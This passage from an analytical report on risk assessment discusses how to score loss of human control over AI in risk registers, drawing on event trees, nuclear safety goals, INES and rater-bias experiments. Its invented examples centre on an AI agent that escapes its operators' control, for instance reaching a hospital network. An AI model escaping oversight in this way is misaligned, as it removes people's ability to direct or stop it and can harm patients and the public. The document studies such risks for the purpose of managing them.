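Most published scales avoid double counting by scoring only the damage that follows a loss of control. The assessor of a risk register can do the same by dropping the intrinsic component. An assessor who wants to keep both components has to ask raters about each one separately and then check that their answers keep the two separate.

### Scoring only the final harms

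An event tree is a diagram that starts from a single event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. In entry A, the starting event is the agent's escape. Suppose an escaped agent has a 20% chance of getting into a hospital's network, and the hospital's backup system then has a 10% chance of failing. Patients are harmed only if both happen, and that harm scores 1,000 points.

| Path after the escape | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage |
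|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never gets into the network | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent gets in, but the backup works | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent gets in and the backup fails | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |

Entry A has a severity of 20 points, the sum of the last column. The escape has no score of its own because it is only the first step on each path, as in the causal paths of *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The damage can't be counted twice because only one of the three paths can occur and each has a single figure for damage.

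A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its root causes, as the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains. A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree at the event they share, called the top event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Engineers first developed the technique for the oil and gas industry, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*.

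In a bow-tie analysis, the top event is usually the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority says in its *Bow Tie Methodology* that the top event should not be the final outcome. An engine failure, for example, is an unsafe and uncontrolled state but not yet an accident. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), the top event is the loss of control over a dam's spillway gates, which release excess water. Redundant sensors make this loss less likely, while manual override and emergency procedures limit the damage afterwards.

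A bow-tie diagram for entry A would have the escape in the middle. Limits on the agent's permissions go on the left, since they make an escape less likely, and the hospital's backup system goes on the right. The severity score belongs at the right end, with the harm to patients. An assessor who also scores the escape in the middle for what it might lead to is counting that harm twice.

DASA also warns against combining several top events under one vague description. "Loss of control over AI" would be an example. An agent that escapes from a sealed network and a welfare system that ignores its operators' commands need separate diagrams, because different barriers would stop them and they would harm different people.

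Researchers disagree about whether such diagrams suit AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adapt event trees and bow-ties to advanced AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered both and decided against them, partly because the diagrams assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control gradually. Carlucci and colleagues also see no basis for putting probabilities on the steps, since no catastrophic loss of control has happened.

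The objection about gradual change seems right, since an event tree would be a poor way to describe a society that hands over its decisions bit by bit. The lack of good probabilities matters less for double counting. If the 2% in entry A is wrong, the severity will be wrong too, but the tree will still count the damage only once.

### Core damage in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have for decades tracked dangerous events separately from the harm they can cause. If a reactor loses its cooling, the fuel in its core can overheat and melt. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends partly on whether the containment building holds. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about half the core melted, but very little radioactive material escaped.

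Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, describe three levels of analysis, each with its own measures. The American targets include:

- Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.
- A large early release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 100,000 years.
- The yearly risk of a prompt death from an accident, for someone living within a mile, should be no more than 5 in 10 million.

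The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had two reasons for a core damage target separate from its targets for deaths, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1982 it proposed a figure of one in 10,000 because the consequences of an accident were so hard to estimate. In 1983 it added that it wanted to emphasise prevention, and it ranked the figure below the targets for deaths. Neither reason implies that a melted core is a harm in itself.

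The NRC's 1986 policy statement comes closer to that idea. The NRC warned that core damage, apart from any health effects, can erode public confidence in nuclear power and destabilise the industry. But these are also results of the accident, so in a risk register they would belong in the consequence component. Contaminated land is another result, and Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, pointed out that the NRC had no goal for it, although Chernobyl had shown how serious it could be. A target for core damage therefore also guards against kinds of damage that the health targets leave out.

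Callan, then the NRC's executive director for operations, was advising on whether to make preventing core damage a basic safety goal alongside protecting health. He saw an advantage in stating plainly that the NRC wanted to prevent such accidents "whether or not" they seriously affected public health. The drawback was that some plants that met the health standard would fail the core damage standard.

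Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, tried to avoid this drawback by recommending a basic goal without a number and keeping one in 10,000 as a lower-ranking target. The commissioners rejected the basic goal three to two but kept the target (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2000). Chairman Meserve voted for the goal but worried that people might think the NRC was now more concerned with property than with public health.

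Core damage has therefore remained a stand-in for harm in American policy. EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, describes the one-in-10,000 figure as a surrogate for deaths from cancer. Some other countries set a binding limit. Swiss law, for instance, allows existing plants no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. A binding limit doesn't make core damage a harm in itself, because laws also limit things, such as driving speed, for the harm they can lead to.

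A company could likewise limit how often its agents escape without giving the escapes any points. Suppose it will accept 1 point of later damage a year, and each escape causes an expected 20 points of it. The limit should then be 1 / 20 = 0.05 escapes a year, or one every 20 years. If the company scores the later damage, it should not also add a penalty for exceeding the limit, because it derived the limit from that damage and would be counting it twice.

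Such a limit can also apply to entry C, the escape inside a sealed network, which scores zero when only final harms count. But it would have the drawback Callan identified, because a company whose agents only ever escaped inside sealed networks could break the limit even if it expected no damage.

Whether a score of zero for entry C is a problem depends on what the organisation values. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the ISO/IEC Guide 51 definition of risk for the most advanced AI, because the main aim there is to protect life and physical safety. Scoring only final harms fits that definition well. For a public body that values self-government, the problem is much larger than the 10 points missing from entry C. The welfare system that escaped its operators' control but worked well would score 5 instead of 35 and rank below entry A.

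The public body could keep the event tree and add the loss of self-government as a final harm at the end of every path. Carlucci and colleagues do something similar, without scores, in their analysis of an AI coding agent inside a company. Their list of losses includes the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, alongside the loss of its intellectual property. In entry A, each of the three paths would gain 10 points, and the total would again be 30. But the assessor can't derive the 10 points from the tree and has to get them from raters.

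### Paired questions

The assessor can give the register two columns, one for each component, and use two methods to fill in the intrinsic column. The simpler method is a direct question:

> An AI agent permanently leaves its operator's control. It can still affect people, and nobody can direct, modify or stop it. As it turns out, it never does any damage. How many harm points would you give this loss of control? Zero is an acceptable answer.

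The other method is a comparison between two cases with the same later damage:

> In the "control kept" case, an agent causes a fault that does 20 points of damage. Its operators could stop the agent at any time, but they notice the fault too late. In the "control lost" case, an agent leaves its operators' control for good and causes the same fault, which does the same 20 points of damage to the same people. No other damage ever follows in either case. How many harm points would you give each case in total?

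A rater can score two incidents that cause equal damage, one in which the operators keep control of the AI and one in which they lose it. The difference between the two totals is an estimate of the intrinsic component, the part of the score given to loss of control as a harm in itself. If the rater gives 20 points to the first incident and 30 to the second, the estimate is 10 points. This is a version of Moore's isolation test that holds the damage equal instead of removing it.

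The damage in the comparison should be about as large as a plausible intrinsic score. If the damage were worth 1,000 points and losing control 10, a rater who rounded to the nearest hundred would give 1,000 both with and without the loss of control, and the 10 points would disappear.

The answers of three invented raters illustrate what the assessor can learn from using both methods:

| Rater | Direct question | Control kept | Control lost | Difference |
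|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Carla | 10 | 20 | 35 | 15 |

Ana's two estimates agree. Ben's estimate from the direct question is 10 points higher than his estimate from the comparison. He may doubt that an agent at large would never do any damage, and may have added some points for the damage he expects, which would be leakage. The comparison is less prone to leakage because it shows him the damage.

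Carla's difference is 5 points larger than her direct answer. She may think damage is worse when it comes from a machine that nobody could stop, in which case the 5 points are a real interaction between the two components and belong in a separate term. Or she may suspect that an agent that has done damage once will do more, in which case the 5 points are leakage. The assessor has to ask her which it is.

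Agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out leakage. Someone who ignored the words "no other damage ever follows" could add the same 10 points for imagined damage both times.

Two columns may also raise the total score. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, review experiments on "splitting bias", the tendency to give an objective more total weight when it is split into parts. All five studies of this bias found it, even when researchers had told people to avoid it. These experiments measured how people weight objectives, not how they score severity, but the same thing could easily happen in a risk register, where entry A might gain points simply because it has two boxes and entry B has one.

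### Recording later damage in one entry

Even when the columns are perfectly separate, an assessor can record the same damage in two rows. Entry D, "escaped agent disrupts a hospital", covers damage that is already in entry A. The assessor can avoid counting it twice by recording the damage in one entry and linking to it from the other.

If the damage stays in A, then A has a level of risk of 1.5 points a year and D has none. If the assessor moves it to D, then A keeps only the intrinsic component, which is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points a year, and D has 1 point a year. The total is 1.5 either way, but the ranking can change. Suppose another entry has a level of risk of 1.2 points a year. With the damage in D, both A and D rank below that entry, even though preventing escapes would remove 1.5 points a year. Leaving the damage in A is usually better because the organisation can then see how much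 preventing an escape would achieve.

Damage with several causes is harder to place. Suppose the register has an entry for all hospital failures, worth 4 points a year, and escaped agents account for 1 of those points. The assessor can leave that point in A, reduce the hospital entry to 3 points and link the two. But a better backup system might prevent all 4 points of damage, so anyone deciding whether to buy one has to follow the link and add the missing point back.

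These links take work to maintain, especially between organisations. Carlucci and colleagues keep losses to a developer apart from losses to society, since mixing them would blur the boundary of the system they are studying. A developer's register might then list injured patients as a legal liability, while a government's register lists the same patients as injuries. Each register could be correct, but anyone merging them would need to find the duplicates.

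### Testing raters for leakage

The intrinsic component should stay the same if only the chance of later damage changes. To measure leakage, an assessor can write two versions of entry A that differ only in the hospital's backup system. In one version the backup never fails, so the consequence component is zero. In the other it fails 10% of the time, so the consequence component is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 points. Raters then give each version an intrinsic score, knowing that later damage has its own column.

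Suppose the average intrinsic score is 10 when the backup never fails and 20 when it sometimes does. The leakage is the rise in the intrinsic score divided by the rise in the consequence component:

k = (20 − 10) / (20 − 0) = 0.5

The intrinsic score wrongly includes half of the consequence component. Without a correction, entry A would have a severity of 20 + 20 = 40, the same as entry B. The assessor can subtract those 0.5 × 20 = 10 points from the intrinsic score, which brings the severity of A back to 30.

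Changing the backup system is better than changing what the agent can do, which could legitimately affect the intrinsic score as well.

More versions would help test whether leakage is proportional to the expected damage. If the backup failed 20% of the time, the consequence component would be 40 points, and a constant leakage of 0.5 would produce an intrinsic score of 30. But raters might give 20 points whenever there was any danger, however small. A single value of k would then be misleading, and the assessor would do better to use the score from the version with no danger.

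The test can't detect points that raters add in every version. If they distrust escaped agents so much that they always add 5 points, even when the backup never fails, the intrinsic score will be 5 points too high but k will still be zero.

Raters who see both versions may also guess the purpose of the test. Marttunen and colleagues mention an experiment in which some students treated the questions as a calculation exercise and tried to minimise the bias under study. The assessor can prevent this by showing each version to a different group, but that requires more raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, each group needs about 16 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference requires about 63 per group. A company with three assessors could instead show them the two versions some weeks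 apart, mixed in with other entries, and treat the result as a rough guide.

### Whether raters can imagine the cases

All of these questions require people to imagine an escaped agent that does no damage, or exactly 20 points of damage. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that anyone can do this, and some evidence on how people score under instructions supports that doubt. In a 1987 experiment that Marttunen and colleagues describe, people compared ways of controlling pollution. They gave too much weight to emissions relative to illness, even though emissions mattered as an indirect measure of the harm. Raters could easily overweight loss of control in the same way, since it is also a warning of harm to come.

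Other experiments have found that people often fail to adjust the weight of an objective when the range of possible outcomes changes. If the gap between the cheapest and most expensive options grows from €100,000 to €500,000, for example, cost should get more weight, but people may not give it enough. But showing them the ranges explicitly reduces this error, and so does training. Clear figures may therefore help more than an instruction to ignore something. An assessor could show raters the consequence column with the 20 points already filled in, so they can see that the score already includes the later damage.

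Most of these experiments asked students to make hypothetical decisions with only a few objectives. Marttunen and colleagues also analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions, and their results mostly agreed with the earlier research. But this evidence concerns weights in environmental planning, so an assessor can't use it to estimate how much leakage to expect in scores for AI.

Marttunen and colleagues also point out that when two ways of asking for weights give different answers, nobody can tell which answer better reflects what people think. This is a serious problem for the paired questions, because nobody knows the true intrinsic score, but it is less of a problem for the leakage test. A better hospital backup should not change how much raters value control, whatever that value is, so an assessor can find the error without knowing the right score. The test therefore works even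 if raters struggle to imagine harmless escapes, as long as that difficulty makes their scores differ between the versions.

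## Rules for combining the two scores

Once raters have scored the two components separately, the assessor needs a rule for combining them into one severity score. In the invented register, entry A (the agent at large) has 10 points for the loss of control and 20 for later damage. Entry B (the failure under full control) has 0 and 40, and entry C (the agent in a sealed network) has 10 and 0. If raters also count all of A's expected damage in its loss-of-control score, A's scores become 30 and 20.

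### Adding the scores or taking the higher one

The plain sum gives the correct severities of 30, 40 and 10 when the two scores use the same units and don't overlap, but it doesn't correct for leakage, which can rank A above B. Other rules are worth considering only because raters' scores often don't meet these conditions.

Taking the higher of the two scores gives 20, 40 and 10. This rule can't count the same damage twice within an entry because it uses only one of the scores. Even with complete leakage, A only reaches 30, its correct total. More generally, with leakage k the result is the higher of I + kC and C, and neither can exceed the entry's true severity, I + C.

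The rule's drawback is that it ignores the smaller component, as does MIT FutureTech's instruction to use the highest level. Entry A therefore scores 20 instead of 30. The rule also gives no credit for repairing the smaller component. If the operator gave people back their say over A's agent without making the damage any less likely, A's severity should fall from 30 to 20, but its score would stay at 20.

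### Multipliers and minimum scores

An assessor could drop the intrinsic column and multiply the consequence score by 1.5 whenever people lose control. The three entries would then score 30, 40 and 0, with the harmless case at 0 because it has no consequence score to multiply. A's score is right only because its intrinsic component happens to be half its consequence component. The welfare system that escaped its operators but worked well, with an intrinsic component of 30 and a consequence component of 5, would score 7.5 instead of 35.

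A multiplier can also hide double counting. Someone who defends the 1.5 multiplier by arguing that escaped agents do damage for longer is counting that extra damage twice, since the 20 points should already include it. A better defence would be that the same damage is worse when nobody could have stopped the system. This would be an interaction between the two harms, which needs its own term.

Another option is to set a minimum score. If every loss of control scores at least 25 and the assessor otherwise uses the consequence score, the entries score 25, 40 and 25. An agent that might bring down a hospital then gets the same score as one that can't reach anything. If a company moved A's agent into a sealed network, it would remove all the expected damage, but the score in its register would stay at 25.

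A minimum score stops people from using an optimistic forecast to reduce an escape's score to zero, because entry A stays at 25 however low they put the chance of damage. This is useful for deciding which incidents a manager has to look at, but it is a poor way to rank them.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on the intrinsic score and the rest on the consequence score:

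score = w × intrinsic + (1 − w) × consequence

Entry A scores 10w + 20(1 − w) = 20 − 10w, and entry B scores 40(1 − w), so A scores higher than B when w is above 2/3. With complete leakage, A scores 30w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 10w, and scores higher than B when w is above 0.4.

| Weight on the intrinsic score (w) | A, clean scores | A, complete leakage | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 22 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
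| 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 28 | 8 |

At any weight between 0.4 and 0.67, leakage alone reverses the ranking. A low weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. At w = 0.2, leakage adds 4 points to A, compared with 20 under the plain sum. With complete leakage, A's expected damage gets a weight of w in one column and 1 − w in the other, for a total of 1, while B's gets only 1 − w. At w = 0.4, a point of damage therefore counts for 1 in A and 0.6 in B.

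Choosing a low weight as a precaution against leakage also shrinks the legitimate part of the intrinsic score. At w = 0.2, entry C scores 2 and entry B scores 32, a ratio of 1 to 16, when the correct ratio is 1 to 4. Measuring the leakage and subtracting it would be better.

If both columns are in harm points, only equal weights reproduce the correct ranking in every case, because the points already measure how bad each harm is. Unequal weights make sense when raters have scored each column on its own scale, say from 0 to 100, and the weights convert between the two. The Department for Communities and Local Government warns that scores and weights depend on judgements about whose preferences they represent. None of the published AI scales described above gives numerical weights for both components, so an assessor has to choose w by deciding how much control is worth.

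### Harms that are worse together

Sums and weighted averages both assume that a loss of control is equally bad whether or not damage follows. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a multiplicative utility function that drops this assumption. For two harms X and Y, each scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst case), it is

total = aX + bY + (1 − a − b)XY

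Here a is the total for the worst loss of control with no damage, and b is the total for the worst damage with control kept. When both are at their worst, the total is 1. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, they add up to 0.8, and the last term adds the other 0.2 when both harms are at their worst. If a and b add up to 1, the last term is zero and the formula is an ordinary weighted average.

The last term can also be negative. If an AI system took control and then killed everyone, nobody would be left to live without self-government, so adding a full score for its permanent loss to a full score for extinction might overstate the total.

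The formula requires that people's preferences between gambles on damage not depend on how much control they have lost, and that their preferences between gambles on loss of control not depend on the level of damage. This is weaker than what the plain sum requires, since it allows damage to matter more when control is lost, as long as the increase is proportionally the same at every level of damage.

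The equivalent formula in harm points is I + C + mIC, where m sets the strength of the interaction. If the combination makes entry A 5 points worse, m is 5 / (10 × 20) = 0.025. Entries A, B and C then score 35, 40 and 10. Entries B and C don't change because each has a zero in one column.

The interaction adds only 5 points because the damage has a 2% chance of occurring. If the damage does occur, the interaction adds 0.025 × 10 × 1,000 = 250 points. A rater who accepts the 5 points is therefore claiming that a disaster in a hospital is a quarter worse when nobody could have stopped the agent that caused it. Some people would agree, but those who think the patients' injuries are just as bad either way should set m to zero.

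Leakage distorts the scores more under this rule than under the plain sum, because the leaked points also enter the product. With complete leakage, A scores 30 + 20 + 0.025 × 30 × 20 = 65. A passes B once k is above one sixth, compared with one half under the plain sum.

An interaction is also easy to confuse with leakage. A leakage of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 points to A, the same as the interaction. Testing raters with a better and a worse hospital backup won't separate the two, because both grow with the expected damage. The assessor can instead hold the expected damage at 20 points and change how much people lose by losing control, for example by comparing versions of the agent that decide nothing for anyone with versions that decide welfare claims.

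| What the escaped agent decides | True intrinsic component | Extra points from leakage (k = 0.25) | Extra points from interaction (m = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters to anyone | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| As in entry A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Welfare claims as well | 30 | 5 | 15 |

To find the extra points, the assessor needs an intrinsic score for each version that isn't influenced by consequences. Raters can give this score for a case where the backup never fails. If the extra points stay the same down the column, they are probably leakage. If they grow with the intrinsic component and vanish when it is zero, the raters think the two harms are worse together.

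### Why levels can't be added or multiplied

All these results depend on harm points, but many registers have only ordinal levels. Suppose a company uses level 0 for no harm, level 1 for 1 to 9 points, level 2 for 10 to 99 and level 3 for 100 to 999. Entry A is then at level 2 in both columns, while B and C are at level 2 in one column and 0 in the other.

Adding the levels gives 4, 2 and 2, which makes A look twice as bad as B even though nobody has leaked anything. A failure under full control that did 900 points of damage would get 3 and rank below A, whose correct severity is 30. Multiplying the levels gives 4, 0 and 0. If the company numbered the same levels from 1 instead of 0, the products would be 9, 3 and 3, although the risks would be the same.

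Risk matrices have the same weakness when they combine likelihood with severity. Suppose the boundary between two likelihood levels is 10%, and losses of 100 and 900 points are both at severity level 3. An 11% chance of losing 100 points is an expected loss of 11 points, and a 9% chance of losing 900 is an expected loss of 81. The matrix ranks the smaller risk higher because its likelihood level is higher and the severity levels are the same.

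Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors are common. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Loss of control could easily follow this pattern, with many small failures and a very small chance of a catastrophe.

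*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing levels with measured quantities and probability distributions. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, also prefer numbers where they are available, but think the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Where numbers don't work, they suggest building tiers from scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions below. Some organisations will therefore keep using levels and need a rule for combining scores expressed as levels.

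Taking the highest level works because it depends only on the order of the levels, not on how they are numbered. It does require level 2 in one column to be as bad as level 2 in the other. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses this rule to grade AI answers to patients from 0 to 5. Telling someone to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. An answer's overall risk is its highest grade in any category, and a separate figure counts the risk categories it contains.

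All three entries in the register have a highest level of 2, but A has two kinds of harm and the others have one each. Counting the kinds of harm separates A from C, which the highest level alone doesn't do. Leakage can distort the count too. If control had no value of its own but raters entered expected damage under it anyway, A would still appear to have two kinds of harm.

### The nuclear event scale

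Nuclear regulators already use the highest-level rule for events that combine lost safeguards with harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It has seven levels, from anomaly (Level 1) to major accident (Level 7), each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, and an event that kills one person through radiation is rated Level 4.

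The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) tells assessors to rate each event in three areas:

- People and the environment. For smaller events, the level depends on the radiation people received and how many were exposed. For large releases it depends on how much radioactive material escaped, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even in a serious accident.
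- Barriers and control. This covers damage that stays inside a major facility, such as a melted core in an intact containment building.
- Defence in depth. This covers safeguards that failed without any actual consequences.

The event's final level is the highest of the three. The IAEA included defence in depth because most events hurt nobody, and rating them only by actual consequences would put them all at Level 0. But it capped this area at Level 3 because failed safeguards only make an accident more likely. The cap is lower where even the worst possible accident would be fairly small.

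For most facilities other than running reactors, assessors rate defence in depth by working out how bad the event would have been if every safeguard had failed, counting the independent layers of safety that remained, and looking up a basic level in a table. They can then add one level for problems such as a poor safety culture, but can't go above the ceiling.

In one of the manual's examples, a container of highly radioactive waste was moved into a shielded cell while the cell's doors were open, although a key system, radiation-triggered locks and electronic controllers should each have prevented this. The operators soon noticed and closed the doors, and nobody received any extra radiation. The worst possible result was a fatal dose, which would be Level 4. One layer of safety remained, a permit system that required anyone entering to wear a personal radiation alarm. The event was therefore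 rated Level 2, the maximum for a hazard of that size. Staff training had been inadequate and engineers had assessed design changes badly, but these failings could not raise the level further.

A fire at the Vandellós I power station in Spain in October 1989 received the ceiling rating of Level 3. Turbine blades failed, the vibrations broke oil pipes, and the leaking oil caught fire. Hydrogen from the generator exploded, and seawater flooded the lower floors. According to the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's incident database entry *Fire at a generator of a power plant* (2017), the plant lost two of its four gas circulators and two of its four main heat exchangers. Nobody was injured. Foro Nuclear's *The third Spanish nuclear power plant* reports that no radioactive material escaped. The IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* lists the fire under defence in depth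 as a near accident.

The fire did about $100 million of damage, and the owner closed the plant for good because repairs would have cost too much. Neither the damage nor the closure affected the rating, because INES covers only nuclear and radiation safety. Level 3 therefore reflects how close the plant came to a nuclear accident and leaves out the largest loss that occurred.

Adding the levels from the three areas would make no sense. An event at Level 5 for barriers and Level 3 for defence in depth would score 8, higher than Chernobyl. Dropping the lower levels changes the result very little, because each level is ten times as severe as the one below. A Level 4 harm adds only about a tenth to a Level 5 harm, and two equal harms together are only about a third of a level worse than one. The highest-score rule cuts entry A from 30 points to 20, but on a scale like this that difference is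 less than a fifth of a level. The scale is also too coarse to rank A against B, since 30 and 40 points would nearly always fall in the same level.

Anyone adapting INES for AI would have to decide whether an escaped agent counts as a failed safeguard or a broken barrier. As a failed safeguard, the escape couldn't be rated above Level 3 until the agent did some damage, but as a broken barrier it could be rated higher. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is rated Level 5, above an event that kills someone, because of the damage to the reactor core. The IAEA calls a broken barrier an "actual consequence", though it also accepts that a contained core melt matters partly because it makes harm to the public more likely. Copying the scale would therefore not settle whether loss of control is a hazard or a harm.

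The ceiling on defence in depth works in the opposite direction from a minimum score of 25, which makes every escape look fairly serious. The ceiling prevents a forecast of harm from outranking a major accident. It suits an incident log better, and INES is designed for logs and public announcements. Assessors give a provisional level based on what has happened so far and revise it later. The IAEA advises against using the scale to compare the safety of different facilities. The highest-level rule from INES can be used in a risk register, which ranks future events, but the levels themselves cannot.

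### Reporting the scores side by side

An assessor can also report the two scores separately, as 10 and 20 for A, 0 and 40 for B, and 10 and 0 for C, so that there is no total to inflate. A reader can still see that A is worse than C, since they are equal on control and A has more expected damage. But the columns don't rank A against B, or B against C, until someone decides how many points in one column are worth a point in the other. A manager with money for one repair will have to make that decision anyway, probably without writing it down. Leakage can also still make a score wrong. If A's columns read 30 and 20, readers will think the loss of control in itself is three times as bad as it really is.

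Separate columns can reveal differences that a single score would hide. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, studied 1,498 incidents in MIT's tracker, which has separate severity ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Of ten categories, financial loss ranked fourth for direct harm, where malicious content ranked first, but it ranked first for inferred harm.

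They compared the categories using AIH, a measure that Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AI Harmonics* for severity levels with unknown distances between them. An analyst calculates it from incident ratings by plotting a curve with one point for each level. The horizontal position is the share of incidents at or below that level, and the vertical position is the level's rank divided by the number of levels. AIH is the area under the curve, so it grows as more incidents fall at the high levels.

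Vei and colleagues argue that AIH depends only on the order of the levels. This seems too generous. If straight lines join the points, the area works out as

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / number of levels

AIH therefore has the same weakness as the average severity levels in the MIT expert study. If each level were ten times as bad as the one below, a category split equally between levels 3 and 5 would be about five times as bad as one entirely at level 4, but both would have the same AIH.

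The order of the severity levels is enough to rank only some pairs of categories, but those rankings hold however far apart the levels are. One category is worse than another if its share of incidents at or above each level is at least as large, and larger for at least one level. AIH gives the same ranking in these cases, but it also ranks pairs that the order of the levels leaves undecided.

AIH summarises many incidents of one kind, so it can't combine two components of a single entry. Giudici and colleagues combine the three kinds of severity in further indices, but these measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity levels. Environmental harm ranks first on both of their main indices and last on AIH, because nearly all its ratings are bunched near the bottom of the scale. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity. An assessor who ranked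 entries by these indices could put the mildest harms at the top.

### Choosing a rule

The plain sum is the best rule for a register in harm points, provided the assessor has tested the raters for leakage. An interaction term belongs in the sum only if raters can explain why the two harms are worse together. For ordinal levels, the safest choice is to take the higher of the two levels and print both columns beside it, so that readers can also see the lower one. In the table below, the weighted average uses equal weights and the multiplicative rule uses m = 0.025.

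| Rule | A, B, C | A with complete leakage | Counts the harmless case (C) | Single ranking | Works with ordinal levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30, 40, 10 | 50, above B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Higher of the two | 20, 40, 10 | 30, below B | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both columns use the same levels |
| Consequences × 1.5 | 30, 40, 0 | 30, as there is no intrinsic score | No | Yes | No |
| Minimum of 25 | 25, 40, 25 | 25, as there is no intrinsic score | Yes, but level with A | Yes, with ties | Yes, if the minimum is a level |
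| Weighted average | 15, 20, 5 | 25, above B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative | 35, 40, 10 | 65, above B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Side by side | 10 and 20, 0 and 40, 10 and 0 | 30 and 20 | Yes | No | Yes |

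## How much weight control should get on its own

Entry A gets 10 points for the loss of control itself only because its invented assessor chose that number. A real assessor would have to justify 10 rather than 1 or 100. Experiments on what people give up to keep control provide some evidence. Governments and survey researchers also compare control with death and damage, but often don't say how much each should count.

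### Weights depend on the range

If raters score each column from 0 to 100, with 100 for the worst case in the register, the assessor needs a weight for each one. The Government Analysis Function rejects setting weights by asking people how important a column, such as control, is. People may give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even if the options they are comparing are almost equally safe.

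It recommends swing weighting instead, in which people compare the changes from best to worst on each criterion. In the invented register, the worst loss of control is worth 10 points (entries A and C) and the worst damage 40 (entry B). The assessor gives damage 100 because it is the worse of the two changes, and gives control 25 because it is a quarter as bad. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 for damage and 0.2 for control. Entry A then scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, B scores 80 and C scores 20, which are in the same proportions as 30, 40 and 10.

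Now suppose the assessor adds the welfare system that escaped its operators' control but works well, and gives it 30 points for loss of control and 5 for damage. The worst loss of control is now worth 30 points, so the weight on control should rise to 30 / (30 + 40) = 0.43.

| Entry | Control score | Damage score | Total, control weight 0.43 | Total, old weight 0.2 | Severity in harm points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
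| A | 33.3 | 50 | 42.9 | 46.7 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 57.1 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 33.3 | 0 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Welfare system | 100 | 12.5 | 50 | 30 | 35 |

The weight more than doubles because a score of 100 now stands for 30 points instead of 10, not because anyone cares more about control. An assessor who kept the old weight would wrongly rank A above the welfare system.

People's weights can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the range. Marttunen and colleagues report that when large groups weight several objectives, the average weights tend towards equal shares, which would be 0.5 each for two columns. They also cite some evidence that social and environmental objectives get more weight than economic ones, perhaps because they seem morally more important. "Human control" could easily get extra weight in the same way, especially if raters don't see what is at stake in each entry.

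Swing weighting makes raters answer the right question, but they still have to judge how bad one change is compared with the other, for example a quarter as bad.

### What people pay to keep control

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control when it doesn't bring them a better result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired people in a Zurich laboratory as a "principal" and an "agent". The principal starts with the right to run a project. Whoever has this right chooses between two versions, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and decides how much effort to put in. Each point of effort adds one percentage point to the chance of success but costs money. The principal can give the right to the agent. She sets the minimum effort she would require from him to do so, without knowing how much he intends to make.

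That minimum shows what she will give up to stay in charge. In one game, success pays her 220 points under her version and 190 under the agent's, and failure pays 100. If she keeps the right, her best effort is 60, which earns her an expected 136 points after costs. An agent who chose his own version and an effort of 40 would also earn her 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136. If she cares only about expected money, she should therefore set the minimum at 40. If she sets it at 55, she gives up 9 points by turning down an agent with an effort of 50, who would have earned her 145.

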